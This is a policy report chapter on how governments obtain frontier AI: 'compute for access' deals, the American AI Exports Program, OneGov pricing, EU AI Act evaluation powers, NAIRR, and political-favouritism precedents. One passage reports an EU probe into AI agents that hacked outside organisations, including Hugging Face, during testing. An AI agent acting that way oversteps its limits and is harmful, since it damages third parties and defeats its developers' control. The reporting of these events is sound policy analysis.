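Leicht makes the fullest case for imports. He thinks only the United States and China have enough capital, energy, chips and talent to stay at the frontier, and that the most ambitious projects elsewhere would only reach the level America had reached a year earlier. The United States Studies Centre cites a forecast that training one frontier model will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A country would have to spend that much again on each new generation.

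He proposes "compute for access". A government helps American developers to build or finance computing capacity, and in return signs a national agreement that guarantees models for its public services and sets terms for its companies. The agreement should deal with three risks:

- The supplier might raise prices. A country can protect itself by making sure that its agencies and firms can switch to another model.
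- The supplier might ration computing power and put its home market first. Contracts with several providers, in several countries, would soften the blow.
- The supplier might cut the country off. Leicht accepts that nobody can remove this risk entirely, but secure domestic data centres could run the most sensitive applications, and a group of allies could keep a slightly weaker model in reserve.

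Leicht also co-wrote a report on how the United States might promote AI exports to its allies, so he has made the seller's case as well as the buyer's. His argument doesn't depend on that, but it has a gap, because a contract with Anthropic cannot bind the Commerce Department. On 12 June Anthropic cut off its foreign customers even though it wanted to keep serving them. Leicht calls a complete cut-off a "nuclear option" that would wreck the exporter's credibility for a long time. But the June order was short, and the EU joined an American technology pact before it ended. A cut-off may do the exporter less harm than he assumes, at least the first time.

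A guarantee of access therefore depends on the ally's ability to retaliate if it is broken. The Netherlands has the most leverage, because the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print advanced chips. But threatening to withhold those machines would cost ASML sales so that Dutch hospitals could have a better model, and ASML would reasonably expect something in return. Chicago Policy Review notes another drawback: the more indispensable a foreign supplier becomes, the harder Washington will try to reproduce its capabilities at home.

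The strongest case for building domestic AI capacity is limited to public services that cannot stop for 18 days while diplomats negotiate. For those services, a reliable model matters more than the best one. Chicago Policy Review recommends that Europe negotiate for enforceable access while building its own capacity wherever losing it "would be intolerable", including electricity supply, public computing and secure data storage. A government with a domestic model can also negotiate better terms because it can manage without a deal.

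Such projects rarely stay modest. Leicht thinks that a government that has put a few hundred million into a national champion will be reluctant to admit failure, and will make its own agencies use the product to keep the company in business. He jokes that French civil servants spend the first five minutes of each meeting trying to log in to a home-grown version of Zoom, then give up and use the telephone. With AI, the same practice could leave a hospital with a weaker defence because ministers wanted a local company to have a customer.

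Leicht would still give domestic developers limited support, if it is open to all of them and does not get in the way of imports. The United States Studies Centre similarly wants the Australian government to argue for priority access and to invest in critical minerals, data centres and specialised data, where the country has some advantages. Neither opposes a domestic fallback, and hardly anyone on the other side expects a middle power to overtake OpenAI. The two sides differ mainly over how much to spend on the fallback and whether to force anyone to use it.

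On present evidence, imported models are the better choice for cyber defence, where a weaker model can let an attack succeed, and a domestic or open model is good enough for much of the rest of government. Leicht suggests that European allies could share Mistral as their reserve. Finnish and Spanish taxpayers would then be supporting a French company, and their governments would want a say in who could use its models.

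## Access sold through selected companies

The United States has begun to recommend sellers to governments that import AI, through its American AI Exports Program, which promotes packages from selected groups of companies. Other governments have signed agreements with a single developer or accepted its product for almost nothing. In each case, users may later find it hard to switch suppliers.

### How the American AI Exports Program works

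President Trump created the program in July 2025. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) lists the program's aims as stronger relationships with allies and "continued technological dominance". A consortium of companies must offer a "full-stack" package with five layers: hardware (including cloud services and networking), data pipelines and labelling, models, security, and applications for particular uses. For a foreign health ministry, the package could include a data centre with American chips, software that tidies patient records, a model, security for the model, and a tool that drafts discharge letters.

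The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires a consortium to be able to supply all five layers, but lets a customer buy only some of them. The agency, part of the Commerce Department, took applications from 1 April to 30 June 2026. Each consortium needed an American lead company, or "anchor member", with experience of selling abroad, but it did not need a buyer. Companies from a "country of concern" such as China could not take part.

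Allied developers can take part only on narrow terms. Models must normally be at least 51% American-owned. A consortium can include a French open-weight model if an American company installs and supports it. A French developer could supply a closed model only if the Commerce Department accepted the developer as a "National Champion Enterprise", which it will do only in exceptional cases and only for packages aimed at the developer's home country. An American official would therefore decide whether a package for France could include a French closed model.

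The commerce secretary chooses the packages after consulting the departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office. In practice, this is closer to selection than to qualification, because Commerce uses no fixed scoring formula and can weigh its criteria differently for different proposals and markets. The formal rules do resemble qualification, since there is no limit on places and Commerce promises to designate every proposal that it finds to be in the national interest. A rejected consortium may revise its proposal and try again, but the executive order gives it no right enforceable in court.

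The winners become eligible for several kinds of government support. American diplomats can introduce them to foreign ministries, and officials can give priority to their export licence applications. The order also lists loans and loan guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance and feasibility studies. A package gets one or more of these kinds of support only if officials think it serves American interests, and the agencies that lend money still apply their own rules.

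The same order directs the secretary of state to examine foreign regulations that might make American products less competitive. The US government could therefore promote American products to a European ministry while lobbying against that ministry's rules.

### The first 33 consortia

Commerce announced its first choices on 16 November 2026. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"). It picked 33 consortia led by 19 companies, some of which lead several. Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) names Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake among the lead companies.

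Because Commerce published the list, outsiders can check this program more easily than the White House's trusted-partner scheme, but they would still need to compare successful applicants with rejected ones. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reported 78 applications, 45 of which Commerce had either rejected or not yet decided on.

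The Commerce Department has chosen the consortia but not the countries they sell to. Each proposal names its own target markets, and foreign buyers then choose among the packages. Qatar comes closest to being a chosen country. In November the Commerce Department (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence" partnership that allows the export of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American chips there. But that agreement is between two governments and covers hardware, and it isn't evidence that Qatar has bought one of the 33 packages.

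A consortium can also be on the menu without making a frontier model. Salesforce, which mainly sells business software, leads one of the 33. Its package runs on its own cloud system and uses both its own models and other developers', according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). A foreign agency that bought the package would depend on Salesforce's choice of outside models and on those developers' willingness to supply them.

 

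Much of the government's help could go to companies that hardly need it. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urged the administration not to use the program to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. Microsoft already sells cloud services around the world. If a cheap federal loan supports a sale it would have made without one, the public gets nothing for the money.

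Omaar (2025), in *Comments to ITA on the AI Exports Program*, had raised a different concern, that the program might become a gatekeeper for AI exports. The rules partly address this. Commerce can still help companies outside the program, and on 30 November it opened a second route for groups pursuing a single foreign deal. These groups need to supply only the layers that the deal requires, which should help a small company with one good product.

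Staffing may matter as much as the rules. *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reported that officials had warned that Commerce and the State Department had too few people for this work. A trade officer with 33 packages and one meeting with a foreign minister has to choose which packages to mention, and a well-known company has an advantage.

### What the June cut-off did to the program

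The Commerce Department cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models 18 days before applications to the export program closed. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* that officials no longer seemed to care about the strategy behind the program. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy thought joining was still worthwhile, but companies would need a fallback in case the government suddenly removed one layer of their package.

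Sellers still applied, and Commerce received three times as many applications as it had expected. This is only weak evidence that the cut-off did no harm, because companies had little to lose by applying and had probably done most of the work before 12 June. Any damage would show up in foreign orders, and nobody has published a count of those.

Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, expects buyers to remember the June cut-off. He was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance led Europeans to look for other suppliers, and he says the distrust outlasted the reforms that followed. He also counts about 46 countries putting public money into some 135 domestic AI projects. Kerry acknowledges that many governments had wanted such projects before June, so the cut-off can explain only part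 of that spending.

Designation does not protect buyers from another cut-off, because it does not guarantee an export licence. A ministry with a package built around Fable 5 would have kept its servers and applications in June but lost the model that made them useful. A package that can run several developers' models is safer, but it would not help against an order covering all American models.

### Agreements with a single developer

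OpenAI runs a private counterpart to the export program, called OpenAI for Countries, which it launched in May 2025. The company offers governments locally adapted versions of ChatGPT and help with data centres, and asks partner countries to invest in Stargate, its data-centre building programme. The United Arab Emirates was the first partner. This resembles the "compute for access" bargain that Leicht recommends, except that he wants countries to spread their contracts among several providers.

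Canada has backed a domestic developer, Cohere, instead. In December 2024 it promised the company up to C$240 million for computing power, days after announcing the wider strategy that funded it. That left rivals little time to compete, although few Canadian companies could have made a serious bid. In August 2025 the government also signed a memorandum with Cohere about using its tools in the public service.

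Britain signed memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July. The OpenAI memorandum makes a useful comparison with the company's offer to American federal agencies a month later. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government, arranged the offer under a programme called OneGov.

| | British memorandum with OpenAI | OpenAI's first OneGov offer |
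|---|---|---|
| What does the company give? | Technical information for the AI Security Institute, and a promise to explore investment and public-service uses | ChatGPT Enterprise for a year, with training |
| What does the government give? | Cooperation in finding uses for the models | $1 per agency, and a route to federal employees |
| Was there a competition? | None announced | None announced, but GSA invited other American companies to follow |
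| How binding is it? | Not legally binding | A set price for one year, for agencies that choose to join |
| What would leaving cost? | Nothing under the memorandum itself | Retraining staff and rebuilding any work that relies on ChatGPT |

The British memorandum is easy to leave because it contains few commitments. Britain could not use it to secure early access for its testers in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back. The memorandum is valuable to the company mainly because it may lead to government work. Anthropic, for example, began work on an assistant for the government's website in January 2026, eleven months after signing its own memorandum. The timing does not prove that the memorandum won it the work, but a supplier that already knows a ministry's problems has an advantage.

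The American offer changed what agencies used. GSA (2025) announced the price of $1 per agency, and the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* reported that the previous contract price had been $191 per user per year. FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* reported OpenAI's statement that more than a million government employees had access to ChatGPT by September 2026.

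### When staying becomes cheaper than leaving

A company that sells below cost may hope to recover the money once customers depend on it. American procurement rules call this "buying-in" when a contractor expects to make up its losses through later price increases or overpriced follow-on contracts. Nobody has shown that OpenAI intended this, but selling below cost leaves losses to recover whether or not the company planned it that way.

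In an illustrative example, an agency with 1,000 employees pays supplier A one dollar for the first year. Supplier A then charges $200 per employee per year, or $200,000 in total. Supplier B sells an equally good product for $150,000 a year, but switching would cost the agency a one-time $80,000 to retrain staff, transfer files and complete a new security review.

If the agency looks only at the coming year, staying costs $200,000 and leaving costs $230,000, so it stays. Over two years, staying costs $400,000 and leaving costs $380,000, so it should leave. Staying is cheaper whenever the yearly saving from leaving, multiplied by the number of years the agency plans for, is less than the switching cost. Here the two are equal at 1.6 years.

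| Choice | First year | Switching cost | Next three years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take A's offer and stay | $1 | $0 | $600,000 | $600,001 |
| Take A's offer, then leave | $1 | $80,000 | $450,000 | $530,001 |
| Buy from B throughout | $150,000 | $0 | $450,000 | $600,000 |

Over four years, an agency that accepts the cheap offer and stays pays one dollar more than if it had bought from B all along. The offer was still worth taking if the agency then left. But a manager who budgets one year at a time sees that staying saves $30,000 each year, and may never leave.

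Switching also tends to get harder over time. A team that has used a chatbot for a month can change to another in an afternoon, but may need a year once it has built its case-handling around the chatbot. If B loses so many customers to the one-dollar offer that it stops selling to the government, the agency has no other supplier to switch to.

### Checking the defence against the contracts

Laura Stanton, a senior GSA official, gave the main defence of the cheap offers. She said that agencies wanted to try the technology before starting a lengthy purchase, and that the new agreements would expand choice and competition. The record supports her point about faster access.

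The savings are harder to judge. GSA says that OneGov has saved about $1.68 billion, including about $1.4 billion from AI agreements covering roughly 3.5 million employees, or about $400 per employee. But an office that gave everyone a chatbot only because it was nearly free would never have paid full price, so the discount didn't save it that money.

The renewal terms are better than the example might suggest. OpenAI's new agreement runs from October 2026 to the end of 2028, halves the price of usage, and requires no minimum order. MeriTalk reported that OpenAI also dropped its usual fee of $15 per user per month. An agency can stop using ChatGPT without owing anything further, and OpenAI says each agency places and funds its own order.

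But a 50% discount does not set a maximum price. If OpenAI raised its standard rates, the discounted price would rise with them, and GSA's announcement mentions no cap. Competition may still keep rates down, since prices for frontier models have been falling lately. Agencies also now pay for each use, so a heavily used tool could cost far more than the old $1 offer even if rates don't change.

GSA has kept agreements with several suppliers. It agreed a price of $0.42 per agency with xAI, the developer of Grok. Google charged $0.47 for Gemini and extended the deal after it expired on 15 November (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). Anthropic replaced its $1 offer with a 40% discount on usage and no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

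Using several suppliers protects agencies against political changes as well as price changes. In February 2026 President Trump ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but by October GSA was advertising a discount on them. An agency that relied entirely on Claude would have had to pay to switch on the president's timetable, however good its contract was.

Having many suppliers to choose from helps an agency only if it can switch between them. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* warned that employees' habits might tie them to the tools they already had. An agency could limit this by keeping its files and instructions in formats that any model can use, and by testing a second supplier before each renewal. Both measures cost money in a year when staying with the current supplier appears to cost nothing.

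The choice has also been mainly among large companies. GSA signed its first direct OneGov contract with a small business only in October 2026 (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*). By then OpenAI had been supplying federal agencies under the programme for more than a year, and few small companies could have matched a price of one dollar.

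## Access by published rules and open application

In most of the cases so far, officials or companies chose who got access, and outsiders learned the criteria late or never. Two kinds of public programme publish their rules in advance. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators can demand access to a model to check it. Public research-computing programmes, such as the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), take open applications for computer time.

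### What European regulators can demand

The AI Act applies to "general-purpose" models, a wider category than frontier models. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises their developers, can begin by requesting documents under Article 91. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists technical documentation, training data summaries and reports on the model among the documents the Office may require. A developer that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

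The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself if the documents do not show whether the developer is obeying the Act, or to investigate "systemic risks", roughly, large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause across the EU. The main trigger for such an investigation is a formal warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The AI Office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. Its request for access must then state the legal basis, purpose, reasons, deadline and fines for refusing. The Commerce Department gave no such reasons in its June letter to Anthropic.

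Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, evaluators may ask for access to a model's source code, its trained parameters or the computers that host it. They may also ask to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. The European Commission can demand all the access the developer's own employees have, and more. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, so that the developer can't watch the tests and adjust its model to pass them.

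The EU also publishes its main test for which models pose systemic risk. The Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. This measure is crude because it ignores what the model can do, and the classified American threshold for cyber ability may well identify dangerous models more accurately. But a developer can count its own operations to see whether the European rules cover it, and a rival or a journalist can make a fair estimate. Nobody outside the US government can check whether officials there treated two similar models alike. RUSI regards this difference between published and unseen criteria as arguably the most important issue.

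### Who does the testing

The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It normally issues a public call with selection criteria and may keep a standing list of suitable applicants. It can choose from that list without another competition, appoint a member of the Scientific Panel directly, or use the EU's ordinary purchasing procedure. Applicants therefore get onto the list largely by meeting the published criteria, but the Commission still chooses which of them gets the work.

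Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the person or firm shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI developer, and review any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. This seems sensible, because many people who know how to test frontier models learned by doing it for the companies that make them, but it also means the Commission could make a bad appointment. Experts must declare any interests, so an auditor could at least compare the declaration with the Commission's decision.

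A developer can object to an expert but has no veto. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that he or she does not meet the legal criteria.

### Safeguards for the company

Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with other companies' business secrets removed. A small number of its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the unredacted file, provided they don't share it with the developer. The Commission generally has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine, and the developer can challenge the decision in court.

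The Commission can move much faster in an emergency. It may order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if the evidence suggests at first sight that the developer has broken the Act. The clause granting this power does not mention a prior hearing, so the Commission could in principle stop a model as abruptly as Washington did in June. But it would have to identify a suspected breach of a published law and an urgent risk of serious damage, and a court could test the decision against both requirements.

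### How far the AI Office has gone

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission asked about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, put the number of recipients at more than thirty. If that is right, OpenAI or Anthropic would find it hard to argue that the EU had singled them out.

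In October the Commission did turn to those two companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an investigation into AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, over the summer. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later sent further questions about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

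By 6 December, the AI Office had still "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a spokesperson quoted by Bloomberg and cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal proceedings might follow in December or January. The AI Office has therefore used Article 91 several times, but there is no public sign that it has used Article 92 to examine a model.

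The law partly requires this caution. The AI Office must seek documents first when it checks compliance, but not when it investigates systemic risk. In September Regnier, the Commission spokesman, said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). An open letter that Uuk summarises urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. It also called for the EU to be able to verify developers' statements about themselves.

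The summer's incidents may be a poor first case under the Act because they happened during testing, and the Act exempts research. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied at all. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk.

The AI Office also depends on the companies' judgments about safety. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that developers largely decide what counts as "safe", which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose that these are choices. She proposes a public list of such choices so that outsiders can compare them. Hungary has suggested putting EU safety teams inside the labs, which would let officials watch companies make these decisions.

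RUSI notes that labs are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. A tester who finds a fault could help start proceedings that end in a fine. Britain's AI Security Institute cannot fine anyone, which may be one reason developers invited it to test models so early. But that arrangement gave Britain no legal right to insist on access when the White House intervened in September. If Washington tried to keep new models from European evaluators too, a developer would have to choose between risking an EU fine and angering its own government, and nobody knows which it would choose.

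Published rules also control how the AI Office investigates more than whom it investigates. The Office "may" evaluate a model but doesn't have to, so it could test OpenAI's thoroughly and leave Mistral's alone. It could also avoid investigating an American company during trade talks. Consulting the member states makes this harder to do quietly, but some of them have a domestic developer to protect. The best check would be for the Office to publish which models it considered evaluating and why it chose those it evaluated.

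### One application for public computing

The EU rules govern who may inspect a model, but most researchers cannot afford the computers to build or run one. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds research, launched the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. It connects researchers and teachers with computers, data and models that government agencies and companies supply. According to GovExec (2026), the pilot was due to expire in January 2026 but is now becoming permanent.

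Suppose a lecturer at a small American college wants to train a model that recognises attacks on hospital networks.

An applicant first checks whether she is eligible. Granted AI, a grant-search site, lists American researchers, teachers, graduate students, non-profits, public agencies and small businesses as eligible, but does not list large companies. She needs no invitation or account manager. If she has never used a supercomputer, she can begin with a "sandbox", an isolated system for experiments.

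She then describes the project and estimates how much computing it needs. In programmes of this kind, reviewers ask whether the research is worth doing and whether the request makes technical sense. For example, a request for a hundred processors to run a program that can use only one would waste the other 99. Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* describes a monthly allocation cycle, which is much quicker than the cycle for most research grants.

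If the reviewers approve, the applicant gets an allocation, which is the right to use a particular system or service for twelve months. It does not cover the applicant's salary or pay for an assistant. A rural hospital with no technical staff would be no better off with such an award than with a place on a partner list.

Finally, she reports what she did. The pilot's notice to teachers, which Granted AI reproduces, asks for progress and final reports to keep resource providers engaged, give the programme feedback and help publicise successes. Those aims are reasonable, but reports meant to keep donors interested discourage recipients from admitting that they wasted much of their computing time.

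### Who has received computing time

NSF counts more than 800 research projects since 2024. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states. The two figures are compatible if the larger one includes teaching. Both are much higher than the 35 awards made in the first round.

Neither announcement states how many people applied or how the awards were split between universities and small firms, so nobody can calculate a success rate or see who lost. The American AI Exports Program has much looser criteria, but Commerce published the number of applications as well as the winners.

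The missing figures matter because reviewers can easily favour established institutions without meaning to. They have to judge whether an applicant will use a scarce machine well, and a professor who has used one before can more easily show this. Large universities also have staff who help write applications. The spread across 50 states is weak evidence against such bias, since one big university in each state could have taken nearly everything. Sandboxes help a little because they let newcomers build a record. NSF has also told the programme's new operations centre to train users and find out what keeps people from taking part.

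The EU and Britain run similar programmes. The EU's AI Factories combine public supercomputers with staff who help people use them, and by October 2025 the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, had chosen 19 sites. Start-ups and other small firms can apply for free time, and small trials face lighter checks than large training runs. The free time is partly an industrial subsidy, but any eligible firm can apply for it. Britain's AI Research Resource relies mainly on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 Nvidia chips, and on a smaller machine in Cambridge. In 2025 the British government promised to expand the programme's capacity twentyfold by 2030.

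### The shortage of capacity

Granted AI puts NAIRR's combined capacity at about 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 billion billion calculations a second. If that refers to the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, it matches the capacity of about 3,800 Nvidia H100 chips, a 2022 model. In 2025, xAI's first large data centre had around 200,000 Nvidia chips, roughly fifty times as many.

Each team's share is tiny. If 900 awards each lasted a year and were spread evenly over two and a half years, about 360 would have been active at any time. Even if nobody else used the machines, the 3,800 chips would have provided about ten and a half per award. In practice, some teams needed far fewer and others far more. Ten chips are plenty for our lecturer's attack detector but far too few to train a frontier model.

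The new operations centre will not change this much. NSF is spending $35 million on it over five years, or $7 million a year, mainly for coordination, a single website for users, training and support. These services are useful but do not add chips. When NSF announced the competition to run the centre, Congress had not authorised a full-scale programme despite support from both parties, according to FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million*.

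NSF took a year even to choose an operator. It published its call, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), on 2 September 2025, with full proposals due the following February. The San Diego Supercomputer Center announced on 1 September 2026 that it had won. Between the February deadline and that announcement, Anthropic released Mythos Preview and then a successor. A year may be acceptable for choosing who runs a national facility, but it would be too slow for deciding who gets early access to a model. Even a monthly review could have missed the 13-day preview of GPT-5.6.

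### What the companies contribute

NAIRR has more than 25 private partners. CDO Magazine lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia among those that joined the pilot. Without them the programme would be smaller and would offer fewer commercial tools, but each company can decide which products to donate, how much to give and when to stop. A researcher who studies flaws in OpenAI's models may need OpenAI's credits to do it. The gifts can also work like the one-dollar offers to federal agencies, because students who learn on one company's products may later buy them.

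Open applications reduce this problem but do not remove it. A donor that supplies a common pool has less control over who benefits than one that picks its own partners. NSF could reduce the problem further by buying some model access with public money and reserving that access for research that donors might dislike.

| Question | EU Articles 91 and 92 | National AI Research Resource |
|---|---|---|
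| Who decides? | The AI Office, which consults member states before evaluating a model | Reviewers and programme staff, within what agencies and companies supply |
| For what stated purpose? | Checking compliance and investigating systemic risk | Research, education and training |
| By what published criteria? | Legal conditions for each power, with discretion over which models to test | Type of applicant, then a judgement of the project |
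| Who is left out? | Anyone who wants to use a model for their own work | Large companies, foreign applicants and people without the skills to run a project |
| What recourse do they have? | Developers can reply and go to court; unsuccessful experts have no stated appeal | Applying again in a later round; NSF's announcement mentions no appeal |

Both do better on purpose and criteria than the White House programme, but recourse is more uneven. The European rules protect the company whose model the AI Office wants to test, because the company could lose money and secrets. An applicant who loses a year of computing time has less protection, although the loss could end a small project.

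### Computers or frontier models

Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act can give outsiders fuller access to a frontier model than any company's partner programme does. But the evaluators may use that access only to check the model, not to lend it to a hospital or repair a government network. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic's selected partners did.

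The research programmes, by contrast, admit a wide range of users but mainly offer computing power. NAIRR does include some access to commercial models. At its launch in 2024, OpenAI pledged up to $1 million in credits for research on safety and social effects, and Anthropic offered Claude to ten researchers working on climate change. Both offers provided small amounts of access to hosted models, and NSF does not promise early access or fewer safeguards in its description of the permanent programme. The AI Factories and Britain's AI Research Resource also mainly provide computing power.

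Our lecturer could therefore use her allocation to train her own small model or run an open-weight one that fits on the machine. To test her detector against attacks written by Mythos, she would still have to apply to Anthropic like everyone else.

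## Two measured precedents: tariff exemptions and pandemic contracts

Outsiders cannot yet compare the organisations that the White House cleared for early access with those it turned down. Researchers and auditors have made that comparison for two benefits that governments gave out in a hurry: exemptions from American tariffs on Chinese goods, and British contracts for protective equipment during the Covid-19 pandemic. Firms with political connections succeeded more often in both cases, though that alone does not prove favouritism.

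### How a company escaped a tariff

In July 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), the White House's trade agency, began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods. Within 14 months the tariffs covered almost all imports from China, worth about $550 billion a year, at an average rate of about 20%.

A company that relied on a Chinese product could ask USTR to exempt that product from the tariff. It filed a separate request for each product and stated whether it could buy a substitute elsewhere. USTR alone decided. An approval cancelled the tariff from the day the tariff began, lasted a year, and could be renewed. It also covered every company importing the same product, so a successful applicant might help its competitors.

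Under USTR's published criteria, a request had a better chance if the tariff would seriously harm American interests, if no substitute existed outside China, or if the product was not strategically important to China. To assess strategic importance, USTR looked at "Made in China 2025", Beijing's plan for its high-tech industries. The plan is so loosely worded that many applicants left the question on strategic importance blank or misunderstood it.

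### What political donations predicted

*The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested whether politics affected tariff exemption decisions. Companies had filed 52,747 requests by January 2020. The paper examined the 7,015 from publicly traded firms with complete data. USTR approved 14.6% of these.

The study measured donations through political action committees, which collect money from a company's managers, staff and shareholders because the company cannot give directly to candidates. The donations were from the 2016 election cycle, before the tariffs existed, so firms could not have given the money to escape them.

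The study's main model is a probit, a standard way to estimate how several factors change the chance of a yes-or-no result:

P(approval) = Φ(a + b₁R + b₂D + b₃L + controls)

R and D are donations to Republicans and Democrats, and L is spending on lobbying, all divided by the firm's total assets. The function Φ turns the sum into a probability. The controls include the firm's size and profits, its industry, the broad type of product and the round of tariffs. The estimates below come from a version that also includes USTR's own criteria.

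| Difference between applications | Estimated change in the chance of approval |
|---|---|
| Donations to Republicans higher by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely firms vary) | +3.94 percentage points |
| Donations to Democrats higher by one standard deviation | −3.40 points |
| Lobbying higher by one standard deviation | +2.15 points |
| A substitute exists outside China | −3.3 points |
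| The product falls under China's industrial plan | −67.3 points |

From an average of 14.6%, the chance of approval rises to about 18.5% for the larger Republican donor and falls to about 11.2% for the larger Democratic donor. The researchers estimate that political spending added a net 94 approvals to the roughly 930 that USTR would have given anyway. The number of firms affected is higher than 94, because some gained an exemption and others lost one.

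The official criteria still mattered more than politics. USTR almost never exempted products covered by the Chinese plan, which made up 38.6% of the sample. The study calls its 67-point estimate of the gap almost implausibly large, and simple arithmetic suggests a smaller one. If nearly all the approvals went to other products, about 24% of requests for them succeeded. Some products covered by the plan did win exemptions. Meco, a Tennessee grill maker, for example, won several for its parts after spending $40,000 on lobbying.

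### Whether the donations made the difference

Companies that donated to Republicans might have had stronger requests for some other reason. Fotak and colleagues tried to rule this out by excluding Republican-leaning states and the industries that give most to Republicans, and by controlling for jobs and each firm's exposure to political risk. The results for donations held up, although the effect of lobbying lost statistical significance in several tests. The donation results also held in about the closest comparison the data allow, between companies that requested exemptions for the same product code and received different answers.

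The penalty for Democratic donors is the hardest result to explain without political favoritism. If donors did better because their political contacts helped them give officials better information, donors to either party should have benefited.

Other details fit less well with a simple sale of favours. Firms that gave to President Trump's inauguration did no better than others. Donations were also small relative to the value of an exemption. The average firm gave Republicans about $2 per million dollars of assets, or roughly $14,000 for a company with $7 billion. By the study's estimate, a single approval added about $51 million to a typical applicant's market value. It seems more likely that the donations mostly marked out firms with other ties to the party than that they bought the exemptions. Granting exemptions because of those ties would still be favouritism.

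The researchers also examined exemptions from the 2018 steel and aluminium tariffs. The Commerce Department handled these requests, posting them and inviting objections, and an inspector general oversaw its work. Among 14,671 requests from listed firms, neither donations nor lobbying predicted approval. Closer oversight may be the reason. But Commerce approved almost 89% of these requests, so firms may have had little need for favours. A comparison of two programmes cannot separate these explanations.

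The published findings also leave out private companies, which include most small businesses, and they cannot show that any particular approval was a favour. They cover only one administration, so they can't show whether officials handled the exemptions of 2025 and 2026 in the same way. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers said they were still obtaining data on the relatively few exemptions decided under President Biden.

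### Britain's high-priority lane

In March 2020 British hospitals were running short of masks, gowns and gloves while governments everywhere bid for the same stock. An ordinary public purchase took more than 90 days on average, according to expert evidence cited in the Cabinet Office's (2025) closing statement to the pandemic inquiry. Officials used a law that let them award contracts without a competition in an extreme emergency. They also asked the public for help, and more than 15,000 suppliers made offers.

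Most suppliers filled in a web form. But officials, ministers' offices, members of Parliament and senior health staff could refer a supplier to a separate "high-priority lane", also known as the VIP lane until April 2020. A caseworker there aimed to phone the supplier within 24 hours. Suppliers on both routes then went through the same technical and financial checks.

The National Audit Office's *Investigation into government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) was the first official comparison of the two routes. The Cabinet Office later gave the inquiry different figures.

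| What was counted | High-priority lane | Ordinary route | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers that won a contract (National Audit Office) | 47 of 493 (9.5%) | 104 of 14,892 (0.7%) | 13.7 |
| Suppliers that won at least one contract (Cabinet Office) | 11.86% | 1.13% | 10.5 |
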